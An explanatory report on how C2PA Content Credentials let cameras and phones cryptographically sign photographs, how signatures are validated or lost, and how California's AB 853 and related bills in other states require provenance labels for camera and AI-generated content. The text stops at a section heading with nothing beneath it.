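# Requiring cameras to sign their pictures, and what a missing credential shows

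## How a camera signs a picture and how the signature is checked

A digital file's provenance is where it came from and what people or programs have done to it since. The most developed way to record a photograph's provenance uses digital signatures. The camera or phone attaches a record to the picture when it takes it and signs the record cryptographically, so that software can later detect tampering. The main open standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Records that follow the standard are publicly called Content Credentials.

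Some lawmakers and technology executives want every camera and phone to sign its pictures, and California has enacted a version of the idea for devices produced for sale there from 2028. Supporters hope viewers could then sort pictures into three classes. A picture with a capture credential, a signed record that it came from a camera or phone, would count as authentic. A picture with an AI label, a machine-readable mark or record that an AI system made or altered it, would count as AI-generated. The rest would be unknown. How well this sorting can work depends partly on what a signature establishes, which is easiest to see by following one photograph.

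### From the sensor to a signed file

Suppose a resident photographs a flooded street with a phone that supports the C2PA standard. The sensor measures the light, and the phone's software turns the measurements into an image and saves it as a JPEG file. The software also adds metadata in the EXIF format: the phone model, the exposure, the time and often the GPS location. Cameras recorded EXIF data long before the C2PA standard existed, and it carries no signature. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that anyone can easily edit it. A person who wants to make the flood appear to have happened last year, or in another town, can type in a new date or location.

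The phone next assembles a set of statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. Every record must contain at least two (C2PA, 2025). One describes what happened to the file, such as "created", and the other ties the record to this particular file. The phone may add others, such as a thumbnail or details of the device. A field called "digitalSourceType" distinguishes camera captures from AI output and from mixtures of the two, as Katz (2026) describes in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*. The same kind of record can therefore serve as a capture credential or as an AI label, depending on the value of this field.

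The signer vouches for only some of the statements in the record. In version 2.3 of its technical specification, C2PA (2026) divides assertions into "created" ones, which it attributes to the signer, and "gathered" ones, which it does not. Information that a person types in belongs in the gathered group. If the photographer enters "Main Street, Tuesday morning", checking the signature will reveal any later change to those words, but the phone's maker has not vouched for them. Similarly, the signer vouches for EXIF data, such as a GPS location, only if the phone copies it into a created assertion.

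To tie the record to the file, the phone computes a hash, a short number calculated from all the data fed into it. SHA-256 produces the shortest hash that C2PA allows, which is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known way to construct a second file with the same one, so the hash can stand in for the exact contents of the file.

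The record usually sits inside the file it describes, so adding a hash of the whole JPEG would change the file and make the hash wrong. The software therefore reserves blank space, hashes everything else, and then writes the record into that space. C2PA calls the skipped bytes an exclusion range. A manufacturer can also exclude other parts of the file, such as location data that a user might later want to remove, but the signature does not protect anything in an exclusion range.

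The phone then puts the hash of each assertion into a short document called the claim. It applies a private key, a secret number that the device holds, to the claim to produce a signature. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from the private key and that the claim has not changed. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes a prototype, built with Canon and Reuters, in which the camera's firmware hashed the pixels and EXIF data together, signed the result with a key unique to that camera and programmed at the factory, and appended the signature to the JPEG.

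Each layer protects the one beneath it. If a forger pastes a capsized boat into the flooded street, the picture's hash no longer matches the hash in the record. The forger can replace the stored hash, but then the assertion that contains it no longer matches the claim. Rewriting the claim breaks the signature, and only someone with the private key can make a new signature that matches the phone's public key.

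The assertions, the claim and the signature together make up a manifest, which is the technical name for a single Content Credential. The phone embeds the manifest in the JPEG. (Some formats have no room for one, in which case the manifest can sit in a separate file or an online store.)

### Whose signature it is

A forger could also generate a new pair of keys, sign a new manifest, and write a well-known phone maker's name in it. The signature would be mathematically valid. The certificate stops this, because it is a document in which an organization called a certificate authority confirms that a given public key belongs to a given signer. Websites prove their identity to browsers in the same way. The phone includes its certificate in the manifest, along with those of any intermediate authorities, so that a checker can follow the chain of certificates upward from the phone's.

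The chain of certificates ends at an authority on C2PA's trust list, a published list of the authorities whose certificates a checker should accept. C2PA runs the list through a conformance program, in which authorities and product makers sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that they meet the program's requirements. The listed authorities issue certificates to hardware and software products, so a capture credential on the flood picture would normally identify the phone's camera software and its maker, and need not reveal who was holding the phone.

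The certificate also records an assurance level, C2PA's grade for how well a product protects its signing process. There are currently two levels, and Level 2 is the higher. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, says in its guide *C2PA conformance program* that C2PA sets a maximum level for each product based on its design. The certificate on a particular phone may carry a lower level, because the authority also considers the state of the device when it issues the certificate. Google reports that the camera app on its Pixel 10 phones reached Level 2. The grade covers only the risk that someone has tampered with the signing process, not what the picture shows.

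Certificates expire, but people may want to check a photograph decades later. The phone therefore sends data computed from its signature to a time-stamping authority, an independent service that returns a timestamp, which is a signed statement of the date and time. Anyone verifying the photograph can then check whether the certificate was in force at that time, even if it has since expired. A phone without a connection can add the timestamp later, provided that the certificate has not yet expired, or use a protected clock of its own, as Google (2025) describes for the Pixel. A timestamp shows that the signature existed by a certain time, but it does not independently show when the photograph was taken, which could have been earlier.

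Few pictures reach the public exactly as the camera saved them. Newsrooms routinely crop photographs, correct exposure and add captions, and Starling Lab notes that these harmless adjustments still change the file's hash. C2PA handles this by adding a manifest for each round of edits. If the photographer crops the flood picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor writes a second manifest that describes the crop, includes a hash of the first manifest, and carries the editing company's own signature. An editor that does not support the standard may drop the old manifest or leave it in place even though it no longer matches the picture, depending on how the editor saves files.

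### The check and its three results

To check a picture, software that C2PA calls a validator first looks for a manifest inside the file. If there is none, it looks in a few other places, such as an address given in the file's metadata. If it finds one, it confirms the signature with the public key, follows the certificates up to the trust list, and examines the timestamp. It may also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, for instance because a key leaked, although C2PA lets validators skip the online check. Finally, it recomputes the hashes of the assertions and the picture and compares them with the stored ones.

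The first possible result is a valid record, which C2PA divides into two levels. A manifest is "Valid" if it is intact and was signed while the certificate was in force. It is "Trusted" if the signer's certificate also leads back to an authority on an accepted list. A forger using homemade keys could produce a Valid manifest but not a Trusted one, so a capture credential is only worth relying on if it is Trusted.

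A valid record is also not necessarily a capture credential. It may mark the picture as AI-generated, or it may begin partway through the picture's history, because somebody opened an unsigned file in an editor that signs its output. C2PA explicitly allows this second case. A viewer can then rely on the latest signer's account of the latest step but learns little about where the picture originally came from.

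The second result is an invalid record, which sometimes means that someone faked the picture. Validation also fails if the certificate expired and nobody had added a timestamp, if the authority revoked the certificate, or if an ordinary program resaved the file and left the old manifest behind. C2PA acknowledges that when the hash doesn't match, the validator cannot tell whether somebody changed the picture or whether it has found the wrong manifest. C2PA advises software not to display information from an invalid record, and requires a warning if the software does. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent study by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), shows a picture from an Arizona state pilot program that passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

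The third result is that the validator finds no record. C2PA's failure codes cover records that are defective or missing from the address where they should be, so a picture that never had a record triggers none of them. The phone may have been too old to sign, the owner may have switched signing off, a website may have deleted the manifest, or an AI system may have produced the picture without labeling it. If the picture also has no AI label of any other kind, it has a missing credential and its class is unknown.

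### Watermarks and lost records

A picture can easily lose its credential. When the photographer posts the flood picture on a social network, the service typically shrinks and recompresses it, and often drops the manifest. Even if the manifest is kept, the original hash won't match the copy, which looks the same but consists of different bytes. Losing a credential through uploading, conversion, editing or a screenshot is called stripping.

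An invisible watermark is one way to recover from this. Unlike a manifest, which is stored alongside the image data, a watermark is a pattern of changes to the pixels, too slight for people to notice but regular enough for a decoder to read. A well-made one can survive resizing and recompression. It typically holds very little, often just an identification number that the decoder uses to look up a copy of the manifest in an online store. This only works if somebody has already put a copy there. A watermark can also serve as an AI label without any manifest, as Google's SynthID does.

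The recovered manifest contains the hash of the original file, not of the shrunken copy, so the link between the copy and the record depends on the watermark. Young and colleagues still consider the combination of watermark and manifest strong enough to show to the public, provided that the recovered manifest is valid and the signing took place in a secure environment. They are less enthusiastic about fingerprinting, which adds nothing to the picture. Software computes a hash designed to stay the same after small changes, then searches a database for similar pictures. Different pictures can produce matching fingerprints, so they recommend that a person review the results. Watermarks can fail too, because a skilled attacker can remove even the best current ones with little visible damage to the picture.

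### What a valid signature proves

If the flood picture arrives with a valid capture credential, the viewer can conclude that the protected parts of the file have not changed since the phone's camera software signed them, and that the software's maker holds a certificate from an authority on the trust list. This assumes that nobody has stolen the key or fooled the phone into signing something else. On that assumption, nobody edited the capsized boat into the picture after it was signed, though someone could have put a real boat in the street.

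A valid signature does not rule out a misleading picture, because it covers the file and not the scene. A film crew might have flooded the street in a picture of a flood. The picture might be genuine but three years old, reposted as news with a caption naming a different town. The file would be unchanged, so the signature would still pass. The camera might also have been pointed at a screen. Katz, who heads policy at a company that builds provenance tools, lists this among the technology's limitations, noting that a camera aimed at a deepfake will correctly record that it captured an image.

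C2PA states that Content Credentials do not indicate whether provenance data is "true", and Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded the coalition, write that valid provenance data "is not proof that the content is true." Part of the confusion comes from the word "authenticity", which appears in the coalition's name. C2PA calls content authentic when software can verify that the facts associated with it, such as its provenance data, have not been tampered with. Golaszewski and colleagues use the word in a sense closer to its everyday meaning, that the content truthfully represents real events. A staged photograph with an intact signature is authentic only in the first sense, and a viewer cannot tell from a badge on a screen which sense applies.

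## What laws and bills would require of cameras

Some camera makers have adopted the C2PA standard voluntarily. In California, Assembly Bill 853 (AB 853), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, will require manufacturers to build devices that record some facts about where a picture, video or sound recording came from. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028. AB 853 amended the California AI Transparency Act, a 2024 law about AI-generated content. The amended act also places duties on AI companies and online platforms.

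The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025), written by committee staff, describes three steps that authentication takes in theory: AI companies label their output "fake", device makers label their recordings "real", and social media platforms show people the labels. A year later, the same committee's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) described the second step as labeling "a significant portion of real content". This aim is more modest because it accepts that some genuine pictures will have no label.

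### What AB 853 requires of device makers

AB 853 applies to "capture devices", meaning devices that can record photographs, audio or video. The enacted text gives cameras, phones and voice recorders as examples, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, 2025). The list is not exhaustive, so the definition appears to cover laptops, drones, doorbell cameras and dashboard cameras too. The law exempts companies that only assemble devices. It does not exempt small manufacturers or professional equipment, although two industry groups had asked legislators to exclude sales to businesses.

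It is less clear which devices the start date covers. According to the codified text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.3.3* (2026), the duty applies to any capture device that the manufacturer "first produced for sale in the state" on or after January 1, 2028. If "capture device" means an individual unit, every phone made for sale in California from that day must comply, including new units of a model launched in 2026. If it means a model, the manufacturer could keep making that 2026 model without the feature for years.

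The word "first" favors the second reading, because a factory produces each unit only once. Committee summaries of two earlier drafts omit the word and describe a duty covering any device a manufacturer produces for sale in the state. But the Act defines a capture device as a device that can record, which sounds like a physical object, and it never mentions models, so the text leaves the question open. Under either reading, the duty does not cover phones and cameras people already own.

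The record must give the manufacturer's name, the name and version number of the device, and the time and date when the device created or altered the content. The Act calls this a latent disclosure, meaning provenance information that is hidden in a file and readable by software. Manufacturers do not have to record the location, the user's name or a history of edits. They also do not have to state explicitly that the picture came from a camera, although a viewer could infer that from the device's name.

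AB 853 requires manufacturers to offer users "the option to include" a latent disclosure and to embed latent disclosures by default. Together, these clauses imply that the setting starts on and the user can turn it off. The list of required information appears only in the option clause, so a manufacturer could argue that the default disclosure may contain less, though it would have little reason to build two versions.

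AB 853 limits a manufacturer's whole duty to what is "technically feasible" and consistent with "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. It defines neither phrase. It also does not mention cost, so it is unclear whether a change that is possible but expensive would count as infeasible.

The second phrase makes the duty depend on what standards bodies have produced. If no widely adopted specification covers a kind of recording, the manufacturer arguably has nothing to comply with, and if several do, it can apparently choose among them. C2PA's standard is the obvious candidate for photographs, but AB 853 does not name it. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group that opposed the bill, pointed legislators to its own standard, ANSI/CTA-2125, which covers detecting and labeling AI-generated media.

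### How the camera duty changed between drafts

Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who wrote AB 853, introduced an earlier bill in 2024, AB 3211, the California Digital Content Provenance Standards Act. It would have required makers of recording devices to give users the option of embedding provenance data, and it would have placed duties on AI companies and online platforms. The bill died on the Senate floor, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025). That year the legislature passed Senate Bill 942 (SB 942), Senator Josh Becker's original AI Transparency Act, which dealt only with AI-generated content. Wicks then used elements of AB 3211 in AB 853 to cover cameras and platforms.

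The first version of AB 853 treated cameras much as AB 3211 did. It would have let users turn on provenance records and let manufacturers decide what went into them. Assembly staff suggested listing the required information, as SB 942 does for AI companies, and giving manufacturers time to adapt. They noted in April 2025 that Nikon and Leica had built cameras with the technology but that no smartphone on the market could yet embed provenance data in its pictures.

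By May, the bill was much more demanding. It would have required devices to turn records on by default, tell users about them, and give other companies' camera apps access to the same secure hardware that the manufacturer's own apps use. Senators then heard concerns about whether all of this was technically possible, and Wicks agreed to delay the camera rules by two years. The final law omits several of the May requirements. The table compares the versions with a similar Illinois bill.

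| | March 2025 draft | May 2025 draft | Enacted October 2025 | Illinois SB 3263, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Off until the user enables it | On | On | On |
| Information in the record | Not specified | Manufacturer, device, time and date | Manufacturer, device, time and date | Manufacturer, device, time and date |
| Notice to the user at first use | No | Yes | No | Yes |
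| Indicator while recording | No | Yes | No | No |
| Express right to opt out | No, since records start off | Yes | No, only "the option to include" | Yes |
| Other companies' camera apps | Access to secure hardware | Access to secure hardware | Not mentioned | Access to the same capabilities |
| Devices covered | Any produced for sale in the state | Any produced for sale in the state | Those "first produced" from January 1, 2028 | Those first produced from January 1, 2027 |

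Some of these changes affect the user more than the manufacturer. Under the enacted text, a person could own a phone for years without learning that it attaches a record to every picture. Other changes affect how many pictures get a record. People often take pictures inside messaging or social media apps, and AB 853 does not say whether the manufacturer must make the feature work there. The requirement applies to content that the device captures, which could include those pictures, but a manufacturer might argue that it controls only its own camera app.

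The May draft would also have banned software and services designed mainly to remove latent disclosures, but the enacted law does not. It forbids large platforms from knowingly removing camera records, though a person can still use a tool made to delete the record from a picture.

### Whether the record needs a signature

An unsigned record offers viewers little protection against forgery, yet AB 853 does not clearly require manufacturers to sign anything.

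There is a fairly strong case that the Act does not require cameras to sign their pictures. It defines "digital signature" and uses the term in its rules for platforms, but the camera section never mentions signatures. Two drafts referred to secure hardware, which protects a signing key on a phone, but the legislature removed those references. The Act also requires AI companies to make their disclosures "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent feasible, but has no equivalent requirement for cameras.

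Ordinary EXIF metadata may therefore be enough. Cameras and phones already write the manufacturer, model, time and often the software version into EXIF fields, which is almost exactly the information that AB 853 lists. EXIF is also a widely adopted specification, published by Japanese industry associations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee seems to have had something like this in mind when its staff wrote that "certain latent disclosures have been embedded in such devices for years". A manufacturer that sold only conventional cameras could plausibly argue in 2028 that it already complied.

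The argument that AB 853 requires a signature relies mainly on the law's purpose. Legislators wanted viewers to be able to tell genuine recordings from AI output, and unsigned metadata that a forger can edit in seconds doesn't help with that. The committee analyses discuss C2PA at length as the technology that would make the policy work. A court might also read "compliant with widely adopted specifications" to mean specifications designed for provenance, which EXIF was not. But if the legislature had wanted signed records, it could easily have required them, since it had already defined the term. The more natural reading is that AB 853 permits a signature without requiring one.

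Before the rules took effect, Young and colleagues at Microsoft warned that the camera and platform requirements might lead people to see large amounts of insecure provenance information, such as EXIF or IPTC metadata, that someone has manipulated. (IPTC is a metadata format that news organizations use for captions and credits.) They trace the risk to the phrase about widely adopted specifications, which covers secure and insecure formats alike. They recommend that cameras use signed metadata and that platforms look for ways to distinguish secure provenance information from insecure.

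Suppose someone generates a picture of a flooded street with an AI system that adds no label, then types a real phone's name and a recent date into the EXIF fields. A platform that treats EXIF as provenance data might tell users that the phone took the picture. The platform would have lent its credibility to a claim nobody had checked, and viewers might be worse off than if it had shown them nothing.

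The legislature has since rewritten the platform rules in AB 2713, without clearly removing this risk. AB 853 required platforms to disclose data that "reliably indicates" that content came from an AI system or a capture device. A platform could have argued that EXIF data is unreliable and ignored it. AB 2713 instead requires the platform's interface to reliably indicate whether the attached data identifies the content as coming from a camera. A platform could comply by accurately repeating a false record. The interface must also indicate whether there is a digital signature, which would help viewers who know why it matters.

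### The linked duties on AI companies and platforms

The camera rule is the last of the three parts to take effect. The first, SB 942, requires companies that produce generative AI systems to put a latent disclosure in the images, video and audio those systems create or alter. AB 853 moved SB 942's start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, though Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) gives the date as a day earlier.

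SB 942 originally covered systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. A further amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold with immediate effect on September 30, 2026. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news organization that tracks California bills, the duty now applies to the producer of any generative AI system that the public can access in California. The exceptions are certain video games and, until 2029, systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities.

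The disclosure must name the company and the system, give the time and date, include a unique identifier, and state whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be compatible with recognized industry standards. AI companies must provide a free tool for checking whether content came from their systems. They do not have to label minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting the brightness, so a genuine photograph does not need an AI label just because an AI tool sharpened it.

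SB 1000 also removed a requirement that AI companies offer users a visible label. The Assembly privacy committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) quotes Becker's warning that visible labels could imply that unlabeled content is authentic. Some of that risk remains with the invisible records, because platforms will have to tell viewers about them.

The second part starts on January 1, 2027, and applies to large online platforms. These are public-facing social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services, and stand-alone search engines, that had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months. A messaging service counts if it lets people send content to more than 100 users at once. Internet providers and phone companies are exempt.

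Platforms will have three main duties:

- They must detect provenance data in the content they distribute.
- They must show users whether such data exists and whether it identifies the content as coming from an AI system or a capture device, and let users inspect the details.
- They must not, to the extent technically feasible, knowingly strip data about the type of device or system, or a digital signature.

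The ban on stripping matters most for camera pictures, since uploading is one of the most common ways to lose a credential. But the word "knowingly" may protect a platform whose software removes a record without anyone realizing it, though this will be harder to argue once platforms have to look for the records. Platforms also do not have to keep personal information. A single signed record might contain both a phone's model, which the platform must keep, and the photographer's name, which it need not, and the Act does not explain how to handle such a record.

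The ban also doesn't stop platforms from shrinking or recompressing pictures. If a platform kept the original manifest with the smaller copy, the copy wouldn't match the manifest's hash, and an ordinary check would fail. The platform could avoid this by signing a new manifest that describes the resizing, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it to.

AB 2713 set the final wording of these duties. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a bill-tracking page, the Assembly gave final approval by 78 votes to 0 and the governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026. One way AB 853 allowed platforms to show provenance data was to let users download the content with its record attached. Wicks proposed AB 2713 after copyright owners complained about this option, which they feared would make piracy easier. Platforms that choose the download option may now provide the record on its own, in a format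 that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content. This also makes it harder to move a genuine photograph's record onto a fake.

AB 2713 makes two other changes that affect camera pictures. It extends the detection duty from data embedded in or attached to a file to data "otherwise associated with" it, which seems broad enough to cover a manifest in an online store that a watermark points to. It also extends the ban on stripping to content that users download from a platform, so a photograph should be able to keep its record when somebody saves it and posts it elsewhere. Platforms may still ignore data that does not follow widely adopted specifications.

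The Act also covers websites that let people download AI models. From January 2027, they may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that does not add the required disclosures. The rule is meant to address models that people run on their own computers, where the developer cannot see or control the output.

Each violation of these duties carries a $5,000 penalty. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can enforce the law and recover legal fees. Each day that a device maker, AI company or large platform is in violation counts separately, so a single violation lasting a year would cost $1.825 million, a small sum for a large phone company. The Act does not specify whether each model, or each device sold, is a separate violation. If courts decide that it is, the total could be much higher. The Act does not let ordinary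 users sue for these penalties.

### Proposals in other states

Legislators in Illinois and Utah have proposed similar rules. Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced Illinois's SB 3263 on February 3, 2026. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Provenance Data Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), closely follows AB 853 but includes several protections that California dropped. Device makers would have to tell users about the setting the first time they record something, provide a clear way to opt out, and make the feature available to other companies' apps. The bill also fixes AB 853's loose drafting by stating that the default record must contain the listed information.

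The Illinois bill would set an earlier start date, January 1, 2027, which would have left manufacturers less than a year to prepare. The maximum penalty would be $5,000 per violation, and only the state attorney general could bring a case. The bill shares AB 853's main weakness, which is that it does not require a signature. It defines a "provenance label" as a machine-readable disclosure embedded in the content.

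Utah's House Bill 276, by Representative Ariel Defay, combines provenance rules with separate rules on fake intimate images. According to the summary in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), it would set latent-disclosure requirements for device makers, require large platforms to detect, disclose and preserve provenance data, and require AI companies to label their output. The state's consumer protection division would enforce the rules from January 1, 2027. The bill borrows much of California's vocabulary, and its provenance chapter has nearly the same title as the failed AB 3211.

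Both of these texts are proposals, so neither shows that the state adopted a camera requirement. The Illinois text is the bill as introduced, and the Utah text is a substitute that Defay offered on February 26, 2026, while the legislature was still considering the bill. The idea is at an earlier stage in New York, where Assembly member Alex Bores has considered a camera requirement. The European Union's AI Act requires AI companies to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way but does not require camera makers to mark genuine pictures.

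## The case for signing real pictures and sorting the rest

The idea behind California's scheme also has supporters outside the legislature, who believe that as AI-generated pictures improve, proving that real pictures are real will become easier than proving that fake ones are fake. The Assembly privacy committee hopes that once the scheme's three steps are in place, social media users "would be able to rely on provenance data to identify trustworthy content."

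Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram for Meta, made the argument in a long post at the end of 2025. He expects platforms to do good work labeling AI content at first, but to "get worse at it over time as AI gets better at imitating reality." He therefore thinks "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", according to the passage that Engadget's *Instagram chief* reproduces, and suggests that camera makers could cryptographically sign images at capture. (He seems to use "fingerprint" loosely, to mean signing, rather than the similarity search that usually goes by that name.)

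Adam Rose takes the same view in a 2026 commentary for Poynter, a journalism nonprofit: "Instead of trying to label AI, we must label what's real." Rose is a fellow at Starling Lab, which helped build the Canon and Reuters prototype, so he has a professional interest in the approach. Young and colleagues at Microsoft also predict that attention will shift back from AI-generated content to validating what is real, and they call "certifying reality itself" a priority.

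### Why mark real pictures instead of catching fakes

Detection software looks for differences between generated and real pictures, but developers of image generators keep removing those differences. Researchers can retrain a detector on the output of each new generator, but only after that generator appears. A signature does not depend on what the picture looks like, so someone with a perfect image generator would still need a phone maker's private key to forge the signature.

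The visual clues people look for have the same weakness as detectors. Mosseri predicts that creators will post rougher, less flattering pictures to show that they are human, as a way of saying "this is real because it's imperfect." But he adds that AI will soon be able to imitate imperfect pictures too, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Head Calls Out Camera Companies for Going in the Wrong Direction* (2026).

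Supporters can point to cases where detection has already failed. When Donald Trump posted a photograph of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, journalists hesitated over whether it was real. Rose writes that The New York Times found AI detection tools of little help, while actual deepfakes of Maduro spread online. Engadget reports that Meta has admitted it cannot reliably detect AI-generated or manipulated content on its platform. These examples do not measure how often detection fails or prove that detectors will keep getting worse. But the argument depends only on viewers being unable to rely on detectors when a picture matters, as in the Maduro case.

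A different problem with labeling AI content is that it depends on cooperation. The law can make a company label its output, but someone who wants to deceive will remove the label or use a system that doesn't add one. Young and colleagues note that even novices can easily remove visible marks. They also expect people to create more and more content offline, on their own devices, where labeling methods are easier to hack. AI labels will therefore mostly identify pictures whose makers don't mind the label, such as jokes, advertisements and illustrations. That is still useful, because viewers won't have to worry about a large number of harmless AI pictures.

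With real pictures, the incentives are reversed. A photojournalist wants people to believe the picture, and so has good reason to keep its credential attached. The person best placed to mark the picture therefore also benefits from marking it. But a forger gains from a false credential, so the argument also depends on cameras being hard to fool.

Rose compares the approach to the legal concept of chain of custody, in which everyone who handles a piece of evidence documents it so that a court can be sure it is the same object. He notes that photographers can do part of this without help from camera makers by publishing a picture's hash. People have published hashes in the classified ads of The New York Times since at least 1995. But people can also publish the hash of an AI-generated picture, so showing that a picture came from a camera requires a record made at the moment of capture.

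### The liar's dividend

Signing real pictures might also help with a problem that detecting fakes does not solve. When people know that AI can produce convincing fakes, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as one of them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee raised this benefit to liars, known as the "liar's dividend", in its analysis of AB 853, citing the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. AI labels do little to help, because the accused person can say that the forger removed the label. A capture credential would give the accuser some evidence that the recording is genuine.

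Rose thinks the loss of trust in real evidence is a greater danger than the fakes. In early 2026, after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a video surfaced of an earlier encounter between Pretti and federal officers, and many people online insisted it was AI-generated. This kind of denial is older than today's image generators. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by claiming he had seen fake photos.

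In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022 to test whether the tactic works. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made an arguably offensive or embarrassing remark. None of the four was in office or running for it at the time.

In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no response from the politician or a statement, written by the researchers, that dismissed the story as misinformation. One version of the statement emphasized that it is hard to know what is true anymore, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then rated on five-point scales whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

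Both statements raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal. Across the four experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21, which political psychologists would consider small to medium effects. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of readers who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw one of the statements.

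The effects were much weaker when participants watched the scandal on video. In the first experiment, neither statement raised support. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, the attack on opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but the appeal to uncertainty still had no clear effect.

This evidence gives only limited support to the case for signed cameras. Claiming misinformation worked best against written stories, which a camera's signature cannot protect, and mostly failed against video. The experiments did not include photographs. In the remaining experiment, claiming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologizing did, but it was not clearly better than a simple denial, so politicians may not need AI as an excuse.

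It is also unclear whether the tactic works by changing what people believe. In one experiment, 44 percent of participants who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who saw a statement. In three of the other experiments, which used a vaguer question, belief did not clearly change. The answer matters because a credential can only address doubts about whether a recording is genuine, and won't do much to persuade a supporter who was looking for a reason to stay loyal.

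However, the experiments are now several years old. Between the first one and its repeat, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent to 8 percent, and AI video has improved greatly since then, so the tactic may well work better against video today. There is also some evidence that outside confirmation can help. In one experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim eliminated the gain in support, although that gain was only 0.08 standard deviations. The researchers did not test whether a credential would have the same effect.

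### Why supporters want a legal requirement

Someone could accept everything so far without wanting a law. Mosseri suggested that manufacturers "could" sign their images, and Rose appeals to technology and media companies. The case for a mandate adds the claim that signing is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all the companies took part but each gains little by going first.

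A phone maker that signs pictures has to pay for secure hardware, certificates and software, but its customers benefit little if nobody can see the credentials. Rose points out that email, messaging apps and news feeds may have no way to display a picture's Content Credentials. Platforms, in turn, have little reason to build a display while few pictures have credentials.

Viewers see a credential only if the camera signs the picture and the service showing it preserves and displays the credential. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of new camera pictures get a credential, and that the services carrying 10 percent of the pictures people see preserve and display credentials. If the two are unrelated, viewers will see a credential on only 0.5 percent of camera pictures. If every camera signed, that figure would rise to just 10 percent. If instead every service displayed credentials, it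 would rise to 5 percent. If cameras and services both reached 90 percent, it would be 81 percent.

A law can push device makers and platforms to act at the same time. Consumer Reports, an advocacy group that supported AB 853, told legislators that the bill would speed up the adoption of voluntary standards such as C2PA's. The Consumer Technology Association objected that the bill "attempts to legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available." Supporters can reply that the tools are not widely available partly because nobody has had to use them. This reply is more convincing for platforms, which could display existing records now, than for devices that have no good signing method yet.

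A mandate also helps people who did not expect to need proof. Someone who plans to document a protest can already install ProofMode, a free app that records provenance data. A bystander who happens to film a shooting probably will not have installed it. If phones sign by default, the bystander's footage will have a provenance record too.

The collective-action argument is strongest for cheap phones and ordinary cameras, whose buyers rarely have to prove anything and are unlikely to pay extra for Content Credentials. It is weaker for Sony and Leica, which offer them on some models without any legal requirement, probably because professional photographers and newsrooms value them. Google has done the same on the Pixel 10.

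Another question is who should bear the cost. Engadget interpreted Mosseri's proposal as an attempt to make Meta's problem "someone else's". California partly avoids this by putting duties on platforms and AI companies too.

Finally, supporters think widespread signing would help viewers even when a picture is unsigned. Rose argues that when provenance data becomes the norm, "its absence will warn audiences to be skeptical." No single manufacturer can create that norm, which is a reason for a mandate. Whether that skepticism would be fair depends on how many real pictures would still lack a credential.

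### What puts a picture in each class

The legislature has not written formal rules for sorting pictures into the three classes, but the committee's "fake" and "real" labels imply roughly these rules.

| Class | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Authentic | A Trusted record that begins with a camera or phone capture, with no AI label anywhere in the picture's history |
| AI-generated | A valid record or readable watermark stating that an AI system made or altered the picture, even if there is also a capture credential |
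| Unknown | Neither of these |

An AI label has to take priority over a capture credential. Otherwise, a person could use AI to add a riot to a signed photograph, and the result would still count as authentic.

A picture still counts as authentic after ordinary editing, such as a newsroom's crop. C2PA describes such changes using a list of categories from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The list, *Digital Source Type*, has one category for edits that people make with non-generative tools and another for automatic corrections, such as sharpening and noise reduction, that leave the main content unchanged.

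The category for human edits sets no limit on how much a person can change a picture. If a forger pasted the capsized boat into the flood picture by hand, using a conventional editor that supports C2PA, the new record would describe the work as human editing. Without an AI label, the picture would count as authentic under the rules above. IPTC even has a category for composites made entirely from captures of real life, which could describe two genuine photographs combined into a scene that never happened. To deal with this, a checker would have to exclude heavily edited pictures from the authentic class or show viewers what the editor had changed.

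The unknown class also includes some pictures whose origin is known. It covers pictures with no record, an invalid record, or a record that begins when somebody opened an unsigned file in an editor. But IPTC also has categories for screenshots, scanned prints and drawings that people make with digital tools. A signed record might accurately identify a file as a screenshot, yet the picture would still be "unknown" because it came from neither a camera nor an AI system.

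### Three pictures that are hard to sort

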